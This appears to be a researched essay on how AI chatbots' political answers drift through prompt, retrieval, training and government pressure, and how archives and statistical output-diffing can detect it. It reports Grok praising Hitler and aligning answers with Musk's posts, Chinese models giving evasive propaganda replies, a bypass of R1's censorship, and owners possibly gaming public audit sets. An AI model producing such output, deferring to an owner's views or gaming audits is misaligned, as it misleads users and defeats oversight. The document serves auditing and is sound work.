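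xAI apologised. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it blamed an update that had brought back outdated instructions for 16 hours. One of them told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Ball and Hackemann instead link the episode to the newer instruction about politically incorrect views, and outsiders cannot repeat xAI's internal tests to settle the matter.

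Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the older line does not appear in the prompt history xAI had published. The company was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, so an instruction could be in use without appearing there.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under known system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt and named the left under the July prompt. A version for businesses, which did not have these instructions, gave more neutral answers.

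By 11 July, the updates had moved answers to the right on more than half of the questions. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the New York Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). A system prompt can name a single person, as the February line did, but a general instruction about attitude has effects its author may not foresee or want.

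### Retrieval sources

An owner can also change which documents the system finds, by adding websites to its index, removing them or ranking them lower. Answers change as soon as the index does, mainly on subjects those websites cover. If a chatbot lists its sources, a reader who saves the lists may later notice that a newspaper has stopped appearing. The lists will not show whether the owner removed the newspaper or the search ranked other pages higher.

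xAI's February instruction was partly a change of this kind, since it told Grok to disregard a class of sources. A stranger case followed in July 2025, when a new version, Grok 4, began searching X for Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects. Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, told the Associated Press that users could watch it run the search.

xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduces, was that questions such as "What do you think?" led the model to look up what xAI or Musk had said, so that it could align its answer with the company. xAI then adjusted the prompt. If the explanation is right, nobody had told Grok to consult Musk. Yet until the fix, Grok's answers to some questions could change whenever he posted a new opinion.

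### Post-training and Chinese models

Post-training usually takes days or weeks and requires specialists. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that post-training changes the model's weights, so it isn't a safety filter that someone could remove to leave a neutral model. If the owner keeps the weights private, outsiders may see only a new version number, or no sign of the change at all.

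The clearest examples of political restrictions come from Chinese models, whose developers must comply with state content rules. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 3% of the time. Some answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

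The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so general caution or weaker technology cannot fully explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four released before the rules took effect in August 2023. That is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate.

These restrictions can be very narrow. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that GLM-Z1, a Chinese model, accurately answered all 32 questions it was asked in English on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. When the researchers asked in Chinese, it refused the questions on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, so testing it only in English would have missed the restriction.

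An outer filter could produce the same pattern as post-training. With an open-weight model, researchers can tell the two apart by running it on their own machines, without the company's filters. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) did this with DeepSeek's R1 in *R1dacted* and found that the censorship persisted, so at least part of it was in the weights.

The researchers collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 avoided and that three other models did not flag as unsafe. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these questions it left the reasoning blank and gave a stock reply. About 97% of these replies were positive statements about China, such as the claim that Taiwan has always been Chinese territory, and fewer than 3% were refusals. A study that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of these replies. The researchers also found a way around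 the restriction that worked on about 98% of their sample, which suggests that the training had hidden the information without erasing it.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature inside R1 and another Chinese model, Qwen3, that is linked to alignment with the Chinese government.

What the models refuse also resembles what Chinese censors remove from social media. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the country. The Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than help with expressing an opinion, even when the aim was a peaceful show of support for the government. Earlier research found that Chinese censors likewise worry more about collective action than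 about criticism.

Liu and colleagues could not separate filters from weights in these tests. They explain that the difference matters because a filter affects only the company's own service, whereas a restriction in the weights is in every copy that someone downloads and builds on.

American owners have used post-training for political or social aims as well, and some of the loudest complaints have come from the right. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that its image generator drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War and as America's founders. Conservatives accused Google of rewriting history to promote diversity. Google paused the feature for images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The critics were right about the inaccuracy, but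 the feature was only about three weeks old, so this looks like a bias it had from the start rather than drift.

The wider differences between American models are less dramatic. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and then rated how favourable the descriptions were. The American models differed significantly from one another in how they treated progressive values. The comparison cannot show how much of this difference the models' owners intended.

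### Training data

The slowest method is to change the training data and train a new model. This takes months and a great deal of computing power, but it alters the model more deeply than any other method. The owner can remove whole websites from the data, or documents containing particular words. Ball and Hackemann note that a model cannot reproduce information missing from its first stage of training unless later training or the user's question supplies it. Outsiders can rarely tell what was removed, because most companies do not publish their training data.

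Some developers do describe what they leave out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which presents a model for European languages, says its developers filtered out Russian state propaganda. They reasoned that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, so the Russian-language web mostly repeats the state's position. This filtering is still an editorial choice with political consequences, but critics can read the reasons and dispute them. Chinese companies also filter their data for political content, and the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, has compiled a "mainstream values corpus" for training, according to Ball and Hackemann.

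Governments can also influence models they do not control, because developers train them on web text that those governments have shaped. The strongest evidence comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched the Chinese part of a large public training set for long passages that also appeared in articles the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was 3% to 24%, depending on the term. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have removed few of them.

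To test whether such text affects a model's answers, the researchers trained Llama 2, an open-weight model, further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did a version trained further on ordinary Chinese web text. The version trained on the same amount of scripted news, 64,000 articles, called China a democratic country.

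Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. A further test covered 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language, and found that where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Outsiders don't know exactly what these models were trained on, so the results cannot prove that training data is the cause, but together with the Llama experiment they are good evidence that it is.

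Smaller languages may be more exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million state media articles, finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

A July 2026 study by Meta's Oversight Board, a partly independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, found a related pattern in English. The board put seven requests for political criticism to ten commercial models as a user in Australia. The models were much more likely to criticise authorities in countries such as Britain, Japan and the United States than in countries that punish such criticism, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet against President Trump or King Charles but not against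 Thailand's king. The board could not determine why, but suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data, or that the companies might have weighed their legal risks, which would make the refusals deliberate.

### Side effects and planted material

A new model can answer questions on a political subject differently from its predecessor without anyone having intended it. When Waight and colleagues compared smaller and larger commercial models, they found that GPT-3.5's answers were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English on 73% of questions, and GPT-4o's on 84%. The larger model had probably learned more of the Chinese text it was trained on, including state media, though a user who switched models might have suspected OpenAI of trying to please Beijing. Messing, one of the researchers, later reran the memory tests on newer models and found that they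 completed phrases from state media at substantially higher rates.

A deliberate change can have unintended side effects. On 15 May 2025, the day after the "white genocide" change, Grok questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts of South Africa may have also affected Grok's answers about the Holocaust. If so, probably nobody at xAI wanted that effect.

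Outsiders can also get material into a model's answers. After the Hitler episode, people who asked Grok 4 for its surname sometimes got "MechaHitler", because it had none and repeated a joke it found by searching the web. The people who spread the joke may not have been trying to influence Grok, but someone could plant false history the same way. Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had yet written propaganda to influence chatbots, though they expect some to try.

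An American chatbot that picks up Beijing's version of an event this way is repeating propaganda, but this counts as revisionist drift only if the change also serves the chatbot's owner, as it might if the company wanted permission to operate in China.

### Pressure from governments

In China, permission to offer some AI services depends on the content they produce. Pan and Xu explain that the 2023 measures require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company must pass a security assessment before it offers a service that could influence public opinion. Ball and Hackemann write that the company reportedly has to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. CEIAS,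 a research institute for Asian studies, reports that 611 services had completed registration by November 2025.

The rules' stated aims include encouraging innovation and protecting privacy and public safety. Pan and Xu object that the rules also keep basic political facts from people who are merely curious. They add that censorship is harder to notice when a chatbot apologizes or answers vaguely than when a page is blocked.

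The United States government has used its power as a customer to influence what AI systems say. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which cited the Gemini images without naming Google. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into contracts and collect documents from vendors about how their models work. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures.

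Supporters can point out that the order covers only what the government buys, and that Gemini had misrepresented history. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the order would push companies to abandon work on reducing bias and adopt the administration's views. The only example of dogma the order names comes from the left, which partly supports that objection. A company might also change its model for every customer because a separate government version would cost more. Ball and Hackemann make a similar argument about firms that apply the strictest country's rules everywhere.

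They also think the US Constitution would probably stop the government from imposing outright censorship on AI companies, but that the same free speech protections might let an owner slant its own chatbot. The order lets vendors meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. These documents could serve as a dated baseline, but vendors give them to the agency, so outsiders can use them only if someone publishes them.

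## Which records of AI answers are being kept?

How useful a saved chatbot reply will be as a baseline in five years depends on what else people save with it.

### What a useful record contains

The quickest way to keep a chatbot's answer is to take a screenshot. Suppose one user took a screenshot in March, when the chatbot in the dock strike example named the governor, and another user posted a screenshot of a vaguer reply in October. The owner may have softened the answer, but each detail missing from the screenshots makes an innocent explanation possible.

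| Detail to record | Possible explanation if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Exact question, with any earlier messages | The March user had asked why the governor ordered the shooting |
| Full reply, with links | The October reply named the governor further down, outside the picture |
| Date and time | The October picture shows an old reply from someone's account history |
| Model name and version | The March user was paying for a larger model |
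| Settings, including the user's own standing instructions | The October user had asked for short, cautious answers |
| Whether the system searched the web, and what it found | A newspaper had changed its article on the strike |
| Account and place | The October user was in another country |
| Number of repetitions | Both replies were common in both months |

Even a full record leaves some doubt, because the owner may change the system prompt or a filter without changing the version name. Recording the exact time of each answer partly makes up for this. A Grok reply dated only "May 2025", for example, could come from before or after that month's prompt change.

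Web searches are easy to overlook because the system often decides whether to run one. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) used chat histories that users of four AI platforms had exported and donated. Depending on the platform, the exports included the search terms, the pages found and the pages cited. DeepSeek's left out the search terms. An export is a much better record than a screenshot, but the platform's owner decides what it includes.

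Saving repeated copies matters far more for a chatbot than for a web page. One project on the Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Labs* page traces a US government page on vaccine safety through 879 saved copies, which contain only four distinct versions. If someone saved a chatbot's answer to one question 879 times, the copies could easily contain hundreds of different texts, even if the chatbot's owner had changed nothing.

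A screenshot is better than nothing, as the lawyer Kendra Albert says in *Wayback Machine Director* (2026), an Internet Archive podcast transcript. A saved web page is better still. The Wayback Machine keeps a page's underlying code so that it can try to replay the page as it was, Gold reports in *Inside the old church where one trillion webpages are being saved* (CNN, 2025). Keeping the code normally preserves the whole text and the addresses behind the links.

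### Ask Me Twice

The Internet Archive is also building a public archive of chatbot answers. *Ask Me Twice (Memory in the age of ephemeral AI)* (Graham, 2026) describes a project that sends questions to many chatbots around the world on a schedule and saves the questions and replies in the Wayback Machine, which Graham directs. Some sessions run to several exchanges, which can show whether a chatbot that first replies vaguely gives a definite answer when pressed.

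The project probably grew out of an experiment that Gold described in 2025, in which Archive staff wrote hundreds of questions a day based on the news and recorded chatbots' answers. Such questions can reveal drift only if someone asks them again later, and Gold does not mention repeats. The name Ask Me Twice and the schedule suggest that the Archive now repeats its questions.

In July 2026 Graham called the project "a work in progress" and invited people to help. He mentioned challenges without listing them, and did not say how many chatbots, questions or repetitions the project involves. Without these numbers, especially the number of repetitions, it is hard to know how small a change the archive could reveal.

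The Internet Archive has kept web pages for nearly thirty years and stores copies in several parts of the world. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, told Gold that it spreads the copies out partly for political reasons, since new governments often dislike old records. Requests from companies may threaten chatbot records more immediately than requests from governments, judging by what happened to another set of conversations in the Wayback Machine.

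### The shared chats

In the summer of 2025, reporters found that Google's search results included conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by link. OpenAI withdrew the option that made chats searchable and said it was working to have search engines remove them (Fortune, 2025). Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) counted copies of 110,000 ChatGPT conversations in the Wayback Machine, and 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* gave a larger total that included conversations with other companies' chatbots.

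Historians would value such a collection because it includes questions that no archivist would have thought to ask, but it also includes chats that people had not meant to publish. In one chat, a self-described lawyer for an energy company asked how to get the lowest price from an indigenous community in the Amazon. In another, a user in an Arabic-speaking country had ChatGPT write a story attacking the president, and the chat included enough detail to identify the user.

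Graham told Digital Digging that OpenAI had not asked the Archive to exclude the chats, but that the Archive would probably agree if it did. Hakan recounts in *Edition 5* that a journalist's script later found 101,464 archived ChatGPT pages and downloaded about 10,000 of them in three days. When Hakan returned a few days later for the rest, every request failed and all the chats were gone. Hakan does not say who asked for the removal.

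Removing them was probably right, given their contents, but it shows that an independent library's copy can disappear too. Soviet subscribers could ignore the letter telling them to cut out the Beria pages, whereas everyone who uses the Wayback Machine depends on the same collection. Graham's remark covered any chatgpt.com address. If Ask Me Twice files its records under the chatbots' own addresses, the same policy might apply to them.

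Some copies survived on Hakan's computer, but they would be misleading evidence of how answers vary by country. Hakan (2025) explains in *Edition 6* that the code of each page includes an internet address and a country. These at first looked like the author's, but they belonged to whoever had opened the shared link. For the archived pages, that was apparently the Wayback Machine.

### What the companies publish

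Several companies publish documents about how their models are supposed to behave. Anthropic has posted dated system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, and xAI began posting Grok's on GitHub in May 2025. OpenAI also uses GitHub to publish current and earlier versions of its Model Spec, a long set of rules for its models.

These documents are ordinary text, unlike the weights, so collation works on them. The first Model Spec, from May 2024, had a rule headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The February 2025 version dropped that heading and added a section called "Seek the truth together". Anyone can find this change in a few minutes. But only saved answers would show whether ChatGPT began to answer questions about disputed history differently, because a model may not follow its rules closely.

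An owner can edit or delete any of these documents. Edits and deletions are harder to hide on GitHub, where anyone can download a document's whole history and later compare it with the owner's version. A page on the company's own website has no such protection unless an outsider saves a copy. In the podcast, Graham advises against ever trusting a publisher to do the job of a library.

Omission is a more serious weakness than deletion. xAI's prompt history, for example, lacked one of the lines the company later blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler, and no outside copy of that history could have revealed the omission.

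Release notes, the short announcements that accompany a new version, are mainly useful for finding dates. Readers can't learn which answers changed from a note that a model now gives "better answers". Old copies of product pages can fill in some details. For example, Willison used a page saved in July 2019 to find out how long the text-generating service TextSynth had existed and which model it ran on.

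Outsiders also track AI answers. A pseudonymous developer launched SpeechMap in 2025 to compare how models handle requests for political criticism and other contested speech. The models' owners cannot edit its results, but they could train a model to do well on its questions, and a site that depends on one developer may not last. Businesses also pay for records of what chatbots say about their brands. DemandSphere's *Chat Rewind* gives them daily copies of replies from the past 90 days or more, saved as whole pages. These customers have little reason to ask chatbots about history, but the product suggests that archiving chatbot answers every day is technically routine.

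### Blocked archives, legal limits and cost

If a chatbot searches the web, a record of its answer is incomplete without the pages it read. Suppose its account of a scandal becomes milder because a newspaper has rewritten an article. Only an old copy of the article would show that the chatbot's owner was not responsible for the change.

Such copies are becoming harder to make. In May 2026 Nieman Lab, a journalism research centre at Harvard, counted 382 news sites that ask the Internet Archive's crawlers (programs that visit and copy pages) to stay away. That was over 50% more than in January, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*. Most are local papers owned by five American groups, but the New York Times, El País and Le Monde also block the Archive. The count covers only sites that state the restriction in a standard file for crawlers. The Guardian lets the crawler in but keeps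 its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026).

The publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive without paying. The Internet Archive calls this fear unfounded and quotes Andrew Deck, who reported the story for Nieman Lab, as saying that no publisher could identify an AI company that had done so. The precaution still has a rationale, since some of these publishers license the same articles to AI companies. Graham adds that the vast majority of news organisations still welcome archiving, and that more than 300 local American newsrooms have joined a programme that archives their work for free.

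Saving the chatbot's answers carries its own legal risks. OpenAI's terms of use have barred users from extracting its output automatically. Albert explains that American copyright law helps libraries because the reason for making a copy matters. The law on scraping, or collecting material from websites automatically, depends more on how someone got access, so a ruling against a company that scrapes for profit could also apply to a researcher looking for bias.

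A researcher can avoid some of this by paying for the access companies sell to software developers. But developers often get the model without the public app's system prompt and filters. An archive of Grok's business version, for instance, would not have included the changes that most users saw.

The cost depends mostly on how many times the questions are asked. Asking 10 chatbots 500 questions, 20 times each, produces 100,000 replies. At an assumed price of one cent per reply, each round costs $1,000, which comes to $52,000 a year for weekly rounds or $365,000 for daily ones. Storage adds little. If each reply takes up five kilobytes, a round takes up half a gigabyte, while the Internet Archive saves around 150,000 gigabytes of web pages a day.

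Privacy is less of a problem for Ask Me Twice than for the shared chats, because the Archive writes the questions itself. The replies may still be about living people. Anyone can ask OpenAI to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's responses if they think it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. An archive would preserve what such a person wanted removed. It would also show an answer changing for no visible reason, and outsiders might not be able to tell whether a private citizen had made a fair request or a politician had tried to hide a scandal.

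### Choosing the questions

An archive of answers covers only the questions that someone asked while that version of the model was available. With a preserved copy of the model's weights, researchers can ask new questions years later, but for most of the leading chatbots nobody outside the company has a copy.

Suppose there are 10,000 contested topics, an archive covers 500 of them chosen at random, and the owner softens the answers on six. The chance that the archive covers even one of the six is

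$$1-0.95^6,$$

or about 26%. Besides concentrating on subjects the owner cares about, an archive can improve the odds with broad questions. A request for the main events in a country's labour history might bring up the dock strike when nobody had thought to ask about it. The governor's absence from one such overview would prove little, though, because the chatbot might have left him out to save space.

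Answers are easiest for others to check when the questions are fixed and public. *Supplementary Materials for “Just Asking Questions”* lists every prompt that its researchers gave chatbots about a group of conspiracy theories, so anyone can repeat them word for word. Some are neutral, such as "Who killed John F. Kennedy?", and others are loaded, such as "Why did the CIA kill John F. Kennedy?" Repeating both kinds would show whether a chatbot's account had changed and whether it had become more likely to accept a false premise. But the chatbot's owner can read the list too, and could keep those answers steady while changing others.

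A secret set makes that harder, but the public has to trust whoever holds it. The owner could still identify the questions, because its computers receive every one, and a sentence that arrives from the same account every Monday is easy to spot. The testers can spread the questions over many accounts and mix them with ordinary requests. When they retire a question, they can also publish it with all the replies so that others can check their work. If the answers to the secret questions move in the owner's favour while those to the public ones stay the same, the owner may be treating the public set as a test to pass.

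Neither set can cover future events. Questions added after an event, like the Internet Archive's news-based ones, can cover it, but they have no baseline from before the event, and the first replies make a poor baseline. If police shoot a protester, a chatbot's account should change during the first weeks, as witnesses come forward and officials correct their statements. Replies saved after a court or an inquiry has established the main facts would be a better baseline, so the questions written in the first week need to stay on the schedule for years.

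## How can a real change be told from random variation?

On 29 September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot at America.gov, and within hours it was refusing questions it had answered that morning. Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, reports that the General Services Administration, a federal agency, runs the site. Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok supply the language models, and the answers draw on about 29,000 government websites. The chatbot therefore belongs to the government of President Trump, who falsely says he won the 2020 election.

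### What happened on America.gov

*Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) reports that when staff at the news site Axios asked the America.gov chatbot on launch day who had won the 2020 election, it named Joe Biden, with 306 electoral votes. The Associated Press also got direct answers, but *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the chatbot began declining "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch.

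Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, describes two reversals in one day. In the morning, the chatbot answered a question about grocery prices with official figures that contradicted Trump. In the afternoon it refused the question, and by evening it was answering such questions again.

At about 9:15 the next morning, Lotz asked who had won the 2020 election and got a refusal. An editor in New Jersey also got a refusal, but a colleague in Arkansas still got Biden's name. By the time Axios published its article late that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers again.

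The reports on inflation also conflict. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) cites CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale, who found that on 30 September the chatbot would no longer answer whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, reports that on the same day the chatbot answered that inflation under Biden was not the worst ever. The two questions differ slightly, and neither report gives the time of day.

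### Five possible explanations

The most obvious explanation is that someone in the government added an instruction to refuse political questions. The White House told reporters only that it would keep updating the site, and the General Services Administration did not immediately answer Axios's questions about the chatbot's rules.

David Nesting, a former technology official at the federal personnel office, gave Axios some innocent explanations for why answers might vary. A question may be so close to the limit of what the model treats as too political that the model answers or refuses by chance. Gemini and Grok may handle the question differently. The site also stores some replies for up to two hours, so a user may get an earlier one. Wording also matters, as an Axios reporter in Florida got different results when asking who won and when asking what federal sources say about who won.

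Repeated questioning could have separated these explanations, because each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | What repeated questions would show |
|---|---|
| New instructions | Refusals jump at one moment, in many places and for many wordings |
| Chance | One user gets both answers and refusals within minutes, in the same proportions on both days |
| Two models | Replies come in two distinct styles, and most refusals are in one of them |
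| Stored replies | Many users get word-for-word identical replies for up to two hours |
| Wording | Each wording has its own steady rate of refusal |

More than one explanation may be right. Suppose a site splits its traffic between two models, one that refuses a question 10% of the time and one that refuses it 90% of the time. If the site sends 37.5% of its traffic to the stricter model, users get a refusal 40% of the time. If it raises that share to 75%, perhaps because the other model's servers are busy, refusals rise to 70%, although neither model has changed.

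*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this arithmetic in reverse to estimate what share of requests a service sends to a substitute model. The method requires that the share stay constant and that the tester have separate access to each model. Outsiders can question Gemini and Grok separately, but without the instructions that America.gov adds.

Each reporter asked the chatbot only a few questions, so the news reports support only a rough judgement. Chance alone does not explain the answers from the launch morning well. If the chatbot had refused 40% of sensitive questions from the start, a reporter who asked ten of them would have got ten answers only about 0.6% of the time ($0.6^{10}$), yet several outlets published long lists of answers from those first hours. The outlets may have left out some refusals, and several reporters may have received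 the same stored replies. Even so, the refusal rate probably rose that day.

A new instruction would explain the rise, but not why the answers came back by evening, unless someone withdrew the instruction and restored it overnight. The best evidence would be a dated copy of the site's instructions, which only the government could supply.

### Asking once or twice

As in the dock strike example, two conflicting replies are weak evidence of a change. A system with a fixed 60% chance of answering a question and a 40% chance of refusing will give different results in 48% of pairs (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If four colleagues each ask once, there is an 84% chance that they will get both answers and refusals. An unchanging system could therefore have produced the disagreement among Axios's staff on Wednesday morning.

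### Output diffing

Output diffing avoids this problem by comparing proportions. The tester asks two versions of a system the same questions many times and compares the replies statistically. For the dock strike example, in which a chatbot at first named the governor who ordered troops to fire, the steps would be:

1. Fix the exact questions in advance, and start a new conversation for each one so that earlier messages cannot affect the reply.
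2. Add reworded versions, such as "Who ordered the shooting?" and "Why did the troops fire?" Both versions of the system have to get the same wordings in the same numbers, because a different mix could change the results by itself.
3. Repeat each wording many times, for example 20 times for each of five wordings, over several days. A hundred requests in one minute might return one stored reply a hundred times. The requests should also look like ordinary traffic, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends, so that the owner cannot recognise the tester and send better answers.
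4. Sort the replies by a rule written before anyone reads them. The rule might count the fact as stated only if the reply itself asserts that the governor gave the order. "Some historians blame the governor" would go in a second category and refusals in a third.
5. Check the sorter against people. An AI model usually does the sorting, because there are too many replies to read. Two people should independently sort a random sample from both versions, without knowing which version wrote which reply. If the people often disagree with each other, the rule is too vague. If they agree with each other but not with the model, the model is a poor sorter.
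6. Compare the proportions with a statistical test, and make the test stricter if there are many questions.

### The statistical test

Suppose the old version states that the governor gave the order in 90 of 100 replies, and the new version does so in 75 of 100. Taking both together, the share is 82.5%. The test divides the gap between the two versions by the typical size of gap that luck alone would produce:

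$$z=\frac{0.90-0.75}{\sqrt{0.825\times0.175\times\left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}\right)}}\approx2.8.$$

If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about five times in a thousand. This probability, called $p$, is about 0.005. Researchers often treat a difference as real when $p$ is below 0.05. But $p$ is not the probability that nothing changed, which also depends on how common real changes are.

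The same comparison can be made without a formula. The tester splits all 200 replies at random into two groups of 100 and repeats this thousands of times. The share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one is $p$. For the strike replies it would be a little under 0.01, slightly higher than the formula gives.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses this shuffling method to monitor AI systems automatically. Every few hours, the program sends 800 short requests from a fixed set, converts the replies into lists of numbers, and measures how far they have moved from a baseline. It needs no sorting rule, so it can pick up changes that nobody thought to look for. But it measures only distance, so someone still has to read the replies to find out which fact has disappeared.

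Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. With 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. To address this, Leshin and colleagues add up evidence across rounds and raise an alarm only when the total passes a threshold set in advance. This method can also detect changes too small to show in any one round. In trials on a model they controlled, it detected a different model, a new version and several technical changes at the next check. It took 18 rounds to detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are.

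### Testing a thousand questions

Someone who monitors 1,000 questions at the 5% threshold will get about 50 false alarms even if the owner has changed nothing. About half of these will happen to favour the owner, and a critic could publish those 25 as a convincing list of distortions.

Real changes are hard to find among so many false alarms. If ten of the thousand answers had really fallen from 90% to 75%, a test with 100 replies per version would detect about eight of them, but roughly six out of every seven alarms would still be false.

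Bonferroni's correction divides the threshold by the number of questions. For 1,000 questions, $p$ has to be below 0.00005, which requires a $z$ of about 4.06. The strike result, with its $p$ of 0.005, no longer passes. For the same difference to pass, the tester needs about

$$n=\frac{4.06^2\times2\times0.825\times0.175}{0.15^2}\approx212$$

replies per version, or 212,000 for the whole set of questions. The correction then keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole set to 5% at most.

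Even 212 replies per version may be too few, because luck can also make a real gap look smaller. If the true rates are 90% and 75%, the measured gap will pass the test only about half the time with that many replies. The tester needs roughly 306 replies per version for an 80% chance of passing.

It takes less testing to use the 5% threshold to make a shortlist, then retest only those questions with a stricter threshold, 5% divided by the number of questions on the shortlist. But the old version may be gone by then. Suppose it named the governor 83% of the time, but by luck the baseline contained 90 such replies out of 100. Any new set of replies would then look like a fall, however many times the tester collected one. To avoid this, the tester can collect twice as many replies at the start and save half of them for the second round.

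### Control questions

Even a highly significant result shows only that the replies changed. Control questions, whose answers should stay the same, help show whether the change affected one subject or the whole system.

On America.gov, a tester could have asked who won the 1996 election. A refusal would have suggested a general rule about elections. If the chatbot had named Bill Clinton but refused to name Biden, the restriction would have looked much more like an attempt to protect Trump. A question about renewing a passport would have shown whether the site was failing that morning.

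Testers can also subtract the change in the controls from the change in the topic being tested. Suppose the new version of the strike chatbot writes shorter replies, so it leaves out more details on every subject. If the share of replies naming the person responsible falls by 15 percentage points for the dock strike and by 12 points for similar events in countries where the owner has no interests, only 3 points of the fall are specific to the governor. A tester would need far more than 100 replies to distinguish a 3-point gap from chance.

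The controls can also reveal a fault in the test. At the 5% threshold, about 5% of them should raise an alarm. If 15% do, the replies vary more than the formula assumes, so the alarms on contested subjects are less trustworthy too.

Such variation has many innocent causes. An engineer may move the model to different hardware or compress it to save money. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also lists errors that send requests to badly configured servers. When Leshin and colleagues' program flagged one provider in December 2025, the company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched hardware suppliers. Changes of some kind are fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes in just over four months of monitoring 189 services.

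Very simple questions can also help show when a system changed. Miao and colleagues ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour from a list, because models tend to differ in which options they pick most often. They designed the test for customers who suspect that a reseller is giving them a cheaper model than the one they paid for. The test usually detected the substitution with five such questions and 250 requests in total, which cost less than five cents.

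If these choices shift on the same day as a chatbot's account of the strike, the owner may have replaced the model. But Miao and colleagues found that a change of settings can trigger the alarm even when the model is the same, and that outside testing alone cannot identify the cause. Unchanged choices don't rule out a real change either, because an instruction about one politician might not affect which colours the model picks most often.

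### Personalised answers

Testers usually ask questions from a new account or through the access that companies sell to developers, whereas ordinary users have accounts that store information about them. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) reports a Princeton University audit that measured how much difference this makes. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the last four days before the November midterm elections, a browser extension asked political questions through each person's account.

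The extension asked ChatGPT every question four times, twice with its memory of the user on and twice with it off. The difference between the two replies without memory measured random variation. A reply with memory differed from one without it by slightly more. The extra difference in partisan slant was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale.

On average, memory moved replies 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 replies to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what the replies emphasised. The results are preliminary, and the participants had agreed to install the extension, so they may not be typical users.

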